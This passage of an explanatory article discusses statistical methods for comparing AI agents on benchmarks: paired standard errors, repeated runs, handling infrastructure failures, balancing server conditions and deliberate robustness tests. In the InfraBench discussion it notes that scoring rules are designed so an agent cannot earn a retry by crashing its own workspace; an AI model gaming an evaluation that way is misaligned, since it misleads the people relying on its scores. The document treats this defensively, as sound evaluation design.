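|---|---|---|
| A solved | 265 | 45 |
| A failed | 30 | 160 |

The models had the same result on 425 tasks, so the whole gap comes from the other 75. Miller's paired standard error uses the difference between the two results on each task. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, it simplifies to

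SE = √((b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ (n × (n − 1)))

where b is the number of tasks that only A solved and c the number that only B solved. With b = 45 and c = 30, the result is about 1.7 points, and the interval runs from −0.4 to 6.4. The gap is still not significant at the 5% level, but pairing has removed nearly half of the uncertainty without a single extra run.

Pairing helps because both models tend to find the same tasks hard, and it helps more when their results agree more. If A alone had solved 30 tasks and B alone had solved 15, the scores could still be 62% and 59%, but the standard error would be 1.3 points and the gap would be significant. Readers who see only the two percentages can't tell these cases apart, so evaluators should publish the result for every task.

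Both formulas assume that the tasks are independent. Software repair benchmarks often take many tasks from one project, and a model that handles that project well may do better on all of them. Miller treats such groups as clusters. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the clusters raised the standard error of a real model's score from 0.44 to 1.34. If A and B were repairing code from a few large projects, 1.7 points could be a serious underestimate.

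Comparing many models also raises the risk of finding a false difference. Six models make 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce 0.75 false differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to any number of models. Its overall test gives the same answer as Miller's when there are only two models.

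### How much repeated runs help

A single pass contains two kinds of chance. One is luck in the individual attempts, and the other is which tasks happened to be in the benchmark. Miller separates them in the variance of a model's score:

variance = (V + W ÷ K) ÷ n

For a fixed number of tasks, the variance of the average score is proportional to V + W/K, where V is the variance of the model's true success rate from task to task, W is the average variance of a single attempt, and K is the number of attempts per task. More attempts per task shrink only the W/K term. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with a single attempt, two attempts per task then cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

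The same applies to the gap between A and B. Suppose each model's score on these 500 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.0 point from pass to pass, which is within the range Bjarnason and colleagues observed.

| Attempts per task by each model | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 |

If A still led by 3 points after five attempts each, the interval would run from 0.7 to 5.3, so the lead would be significant. Another five attempts would add little.

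Seah and colleagues report a similar pattern in the joint exercise by government institutes. Uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten attempts were not significantly better than five. Some repetition was clearly necessary, because Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did so on 39.

Five attempts is not a general rule, because the exercise had only two models and its intervals were still wide after ten attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many passes each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs 2 passes for a 5-point difference, 9 for 2 points and 36 for 1 point. The same calculation gives 4 passes for a 3-point difference.

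Those figures apply to comparing agents on these 500 tasks, where every further pass helps. Showing which agent is better on similar tasks outside this set also requires more tasks, preferably of more kinds. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. NIST recommends statistical models that estimate several sources of variation together. In its tests on 22 language models and three question-and-answer benchmarks, these statistical models often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

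### When the machinery broke during some runs

Now suppose that 29 of B's 500 runs ended in infrastructure failures, and that the evaluator counted them all as wrong. That failure rate, 5.8%, is the one Anthropic measured under its strictest memory limits. None of A's runs failed this way. Without these failures, B would have solved between 295 and 324 tasks, for a score between 59.0% and 64.8%. A's 62% falls inside that range, so the ranking is undecided even before allowing for chance.

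| Rule for the 29 runs | B's score | How the rule can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 59.0% | Penalises B for every task it would have solved |
| Exclude | 62.6% (295 of 471) | The remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the full set |
| Rerun | 62.4% if 17 of the 29 succeed | B may get better conditions, or a second chance after causing its own crash |

Excluding the runs moves B from 3 points behind A to slightly ahead. But a fair comparison must also exclude those 29 tasks for A. If A had solved 18 of them, it would be left with 292 solved out of 471, or 62.0%, and B would lead by three tasks. If they were hard and A had solved only 8, A would be left with 302 and lead by seven. Long tasks give the infrastructure more time to fail, so the excluded tasks are unlikely to be a random sample. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends counting infrastructure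 errors for this reason, even when they don't affect an agent's score.

Rerunning is usually the best remedy, but the evaluator first has to decide which failures qualify. In Amar's first round, the program treated a failed request to the model as an order for zero units and logged it as a broken rule. This happened in 22 of 288 decisions for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 8 for GPT-6 Luna and none for GLM 5.3 Flash. Without separate records of the failed requests, they would have looked like erratic ordering and rule-breaking by two of the three models.

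The causes also differed. Luna's failures were clearly the evaluator's problem, since the program had exceeded a limit of 20 requests per minute, and they stopped once it stayed within the limit. DeepSeek's replies had reached a cap of 4,000 tokens. After Amar raised the cap to 12,000, seven requests still failed because the model used all its tokens on hidden reasoning and never gave an answer. Those seven are harder to blame on the evaluator, because a company with the same cap would also have received no order. Amar now reports failed calls separately from decisions, so readers can choose how to count them for their own purposes.

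*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage networks and servers, treats a failure differently depending on when it happens. If the environment fails before the agent takes control, the evaluator retries without recording a score. Once the agent has control, the attempt counts, including any damage the agent does. An agent that leaves the environment too broken to grade scores zero.

This rule prevents an agent from getting a retry by crashing its workspace. If an agent runs out of memory in half its runs and succeeds in 80% of the others, its success rate is 40% when crashes count as failures and 80% when crashed runs are repeated until they don't crash. If users will have the same amount of memory, 40% is the better estimate of how often the agent will succeed for them. But an outage the agent didn't cause can also count against it if the attempt has already begun.

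When a failure clearly comes from outside the agent, it makes sense to rerun the episode instead of counting it. The first experiment in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) counted 30 episodes with connection errors as failures. Later, when the service that interpreted the robot's surroundings went offline, the agent correctly answered that vision was down, but the grader marked this as a failure too. The researchers now rerun any episode in which the connection to that service failed, whatever its result.

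A run with connection errors should be rerun whatever its result, because rerunning only the failures inflates the success rate. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success and the connection errors don't affect the result. If the evaluator kept the successes and reran only the failures, the apparent success rate on the affected tasks would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 84%.

A rerun also has to take place under the same conditions as the original. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), each rerun uses a clean account with the same configuration and task, and the researchers record it alongside the run it replaces. B's 29 tasks would need the same image, limits and number of simultaneous runs as before. Rerunning them one at a time on an idle machine would give B faster replies than A had.

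When reruns are impossible, the evaluator can publish the result under more than one rule for counting unscored runs. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) leaves these runs out of some analyses and counts them as unsuccessful in its paired comparison of scaffolds. It also reports coverage, the share of planned runs that received a score. Coverage in its additional experiments was 99.5% (2,062 of 2,073 runs), so the choice of rule could move the overall success rate by only about half a percentage point. B's coverage is lower, at 94.2%, and the choice of rule can change the ranking.

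### Keeping conditions from lining up with models

A slow server can be harder to detect than an infrastructure failure, which appears in the logs, because it may only make an agent run out of time more often. Suppose models A and B are equally good, and running on a busy evening lowers either model's score by 3 points. If A runs on a quiet morning and B on a busy evening, A will appear to lead by 3 points however often the evaluator repeats that schedule. If each model does half its runs at each time, both average scores fall by 1.5 points and the gap disappears.

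For the 500 tasks, the evaluator could test both models on 100 tasks a day for five days. The two attempts at each task should be close together in time and on machines of the same type, and a random draw should decide which model goes first and which machine each model uses. Strictly alternating between models A and B can fail because a scheduler that also alternates between two machines will send every run by A to the same machine.

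The load on the models' own servers is harder to match. The evaluator can run the same number of attempts at once for each model, but as Amar's experience with Luna shows, one service may refuse a level of traffic that another accepts. Anthropic notes that a developer can reserve hardware for its own tests, which outside evaluators can't easily do. Outside evaluators should therefore publish each model's waiting times. If B waited twice as long as A, readers need to know that before they trust a small gap between their scores.

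Balancing the schedule removes the effect of a condition only if both models respond to it in the same way. Agents can respond differently to the same change. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on Terminal-Bench before and after repairing 28 of its tasks. The overall order barely changed, but Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over 7 points more than the general trend and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents lost points. Many repairs made hard tasks solvable, which did little for agents that could still rarely solve them.

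When an evaluator suspects such an interaction, the remedy is to test every model under every condition and report each combination. Invented figures for A and B show what an average can conceal:

| | Quiet servers (%) | Busy servers (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 63 | 61 | 62 |
| Model B | 64 | 54 | 59 |

A still leads by 3 points on average. But B leads by 1 point on quiet servers and trails by 7 on busy ones, perhaps because it takes more steps and so waits for more replies. A buyer with reserved capacity might reasonably choose B.

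Interactions take many runs to measure. If the evaluator splits the 500 tasks equally between the two conditions, the standard error of the change in the gap is twice that of the average gap, or about 3.5 points here. The test could detect the 8-point change but would often miss one of 5 points. Measuring the change as precisely as the average gap would take four times as many tasks. Testing every model under every condition is therefore worth the extra runs only for the few conditions most likely to affect models differently, such as time limits, memory and the scaffold.

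### Anthropic's 3-point caution

Most readers of a leaderboard can't check the conditions behind its scores, so Anthropic advises them to doubt leads below 3 points when those conditions aren't documented. It chose this figure because moderate changes in memory and processor limits moved its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores by just under 2 points, and this uncertainty adds to the 1 to 2 points that simple confidence intervals already spanned.

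The advice is sensible for the results Anthropic had in mind, but the 3-point threshold doesn't apply generally, because the size of the gap that chance can produce depends on the number of tasks and runs. In a single pass through the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a 3-point lead is fewer than three tasks. If two models each solve about 60% of tasks, the unpaired 95% margin on the gap between them is about ±14 points with 89 tasks and ±6 with 500. Anthropic's narrower intervals require many runs per task.

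How much a difference in conditions changes a score depends on the benchmark and on which conditions differ. In the earlier experiments, changing limits and scaffolds moved some scores by more than 10 points, so a 5-point lead can be just as doubtful as a 2-point lead when the conditions are undocumented.

Smaller gaps can also be convincing. If A and B each made ten passes through the same 500 tasks under matched conditions, and their scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 point between passes, the margin of error on the gap would be about ±0.9 points. A 2-point lead would be good evidence that A was better on those tasks in that setup. The original 3-point lead would meet Anthropic's threshold, but chance or the 29 broken runs could account for all of it.

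### Changing conditions on purpose

The methods described so far are meant to keep conditions from affecting the comparison. A robustness test deliberately varies those conditions to measure their effect, and it needs separate runs and a separate result. Mixing 100 runs on overloaded servers into an ordinary test would lower the average without showing how much the load affects either model.

*An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that a choice made under clean conditions can be wrong under stress. It compares two controllers, programs that manage runs but don't choose the agent's actions, on WebArena Verified, a checked version of the WebArena website tasks. One discards invalid or outdated runs. The other changes how many runs proceed at once when a queue forms for grading. The score measures the reward that the runs accumulate over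 time.

With clean replays of the websites, the filter scored 0.052 and the scheduler 0.045. In a moderately stressed live setting, the filter's score fell to 0.035 while the scheduler's stayed at 0.045. The preferred controller changed in all 12 combinations of two model-serving programs, two random seeds and three budgets. They share the same tasks and the same two settings, so they are much weaker evidence than 12 independent experiments. Zhong and colleagues claim the reversal only for the combinations they tested. The study didn't compare models, so it can't show whether stress would change a ranking of agents.

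A deliberate change creates a new way for the test to go wrong, because the change may fail. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which a fact changes after the agent has seen it. In one, the agent approves an insurance claim, and the correct amount is the claim minus the deductible, or the policy's current limit if that is lower. Suppose the claim is $900, the deductible is $100, and the limit falls from $1,000 to $600 while the agent is filling in the form. An agent that relies on the old limit approves $800 instead of $600.

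Such a failure is informative only if the limit changed after the agent read it. Before any model runs, *EnvOS* therefore checks that the change happens once and at the right moment, that a scripted agent can still complete the task, and that the grader separates right answers from wrong ones. After each run, it checks that the episode was valid before scoring it. An episode is invalid if the change never happened, but it counts as a failure if the agent used up its allowed actions.

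The main experiments kept the change and varied what the agent saw just before committing. In a clinic-booking task, a session's location changed.

| What the agent saw before confirming | Successes by Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder and a link to the original page | 2 of 16 |
| The reminder, the link and the current location | 15 of 16 |

After Kadu and colleagues corrected for all the tests in the paper, showing the location was still significantly better than giving only the reminder and link. On the insurance task, Opus 5 checked the policy again without help and succeeded in all 10 attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts without help and 9 of 10 when the form showed the current policy, but that gain was not significant after the same correction.

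Whether an agent notices a change depends on the task and the interface as well as the model. Opus 5 noticed changes in the insurance task, but an evaluator who had tested it only on clinic bookings with nothing extra on the screen might have concluded that it never does. The experiments can't measure how much harm the change itself did, because it occurred in every condition shown here and there were no matched runs in which the location stayed the same. *EnvOS* does include a control in which an unrelated record changes, which can show whether the machinery for making changes disturbs the agent.

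Kadu and colleagues also tested their checks by corrupting the records of finished episodes. The checks accepted none of the 26 records that people had corrupted using only the written rules. On a second set from an outside source, they caught 25 of 39, while simple log checks caught 4. They missed the other 14, which is a reason to read some records by hand, especially when a surprising result depends on a few runs.
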